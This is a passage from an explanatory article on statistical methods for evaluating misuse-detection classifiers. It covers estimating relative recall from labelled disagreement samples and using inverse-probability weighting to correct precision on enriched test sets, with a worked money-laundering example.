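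To compare the recall of two classifiers, reviewers only have to label a sample of the conversations that one flags and the other doesn't. Suppose the old and new classifiers each flag 5,000 of the 10 million conversations, and 4,000 of these are flagged by both. Reviewers label 300 of the 1,000 that only the old classifier flags and find 30 cases of misuse, then label 300 of the 1,000 that only the new one flags and find 90. The old classifier's extra flags therefore contain about 100 cases and the new one's about 300. If the old classifier caught 1,000 cases in total, the new one caught about 1,200, so its recall is about 1.2 times as high. This comparison takes 600 labels, but the actual recall of each classifier is still uncertain.

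### Reweighting an evaluation set

A developer may still want a fixed test set small enough to run on every new classifier. Such a set needs extra positives, which inflate the measured precision. Inverse-probability weighting, the method Pinterest uses to estimate its rates, corrects for this inflation.

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) applied this weighting to a synthetic dataset for detecting money laundering. The full test set had about a million transactions, of which 0.12% were illicit. A smaller set contained all 1,251 illicit transactions and a sample of twice as many legitimate ones. A classifier that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on the smaller set without weights and 0.123% with them, the same as on the full set.

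Applying the weights showed that seven language models barely distinguished the two classes. Their weighted precision was only 0.94 to 1.03 times that of a classifier that flags every transaction. Without the weights, their F1 scores of about 41% to 51% might have suggested modest success.

The choice of negatives affects how precise the weighted results are. Nitarach and colleagues kept every legitimate transaction that other classifiers had given a high score, and sampled the rest more thinly. With this method, the typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when they sampled legitimate transactions uniformly. The confidence intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average, because an unexpected false alarm in a thinly sampled group carries a large weight.

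The developer's original sample would make a poor test set even after weighting. If the false positive rate at the new threshold is 0.04%, the 8,000 negatives should contain about three false alarms, too few for a reliable estimate of live precision. The positives are a bigger problem because they come from red teams and incident reports, with the biases described earlier. Nitarach and colleagues could keep every illicit transaction because the labels in their synthetic dataset are complete.

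The audited conversations are a better choice, because both classes come from live traffic and the developer knows each conversation's chance of selection. They include 110 real cases of misuse, and a new classifier can score all 10,500 conversations without further labelling. But the weights depend on the old classifier's groups. If the new classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation from the last group, that counts as 1,980 false alarms. The developer should therefore label some of the new classifier's flags before trusting the result.
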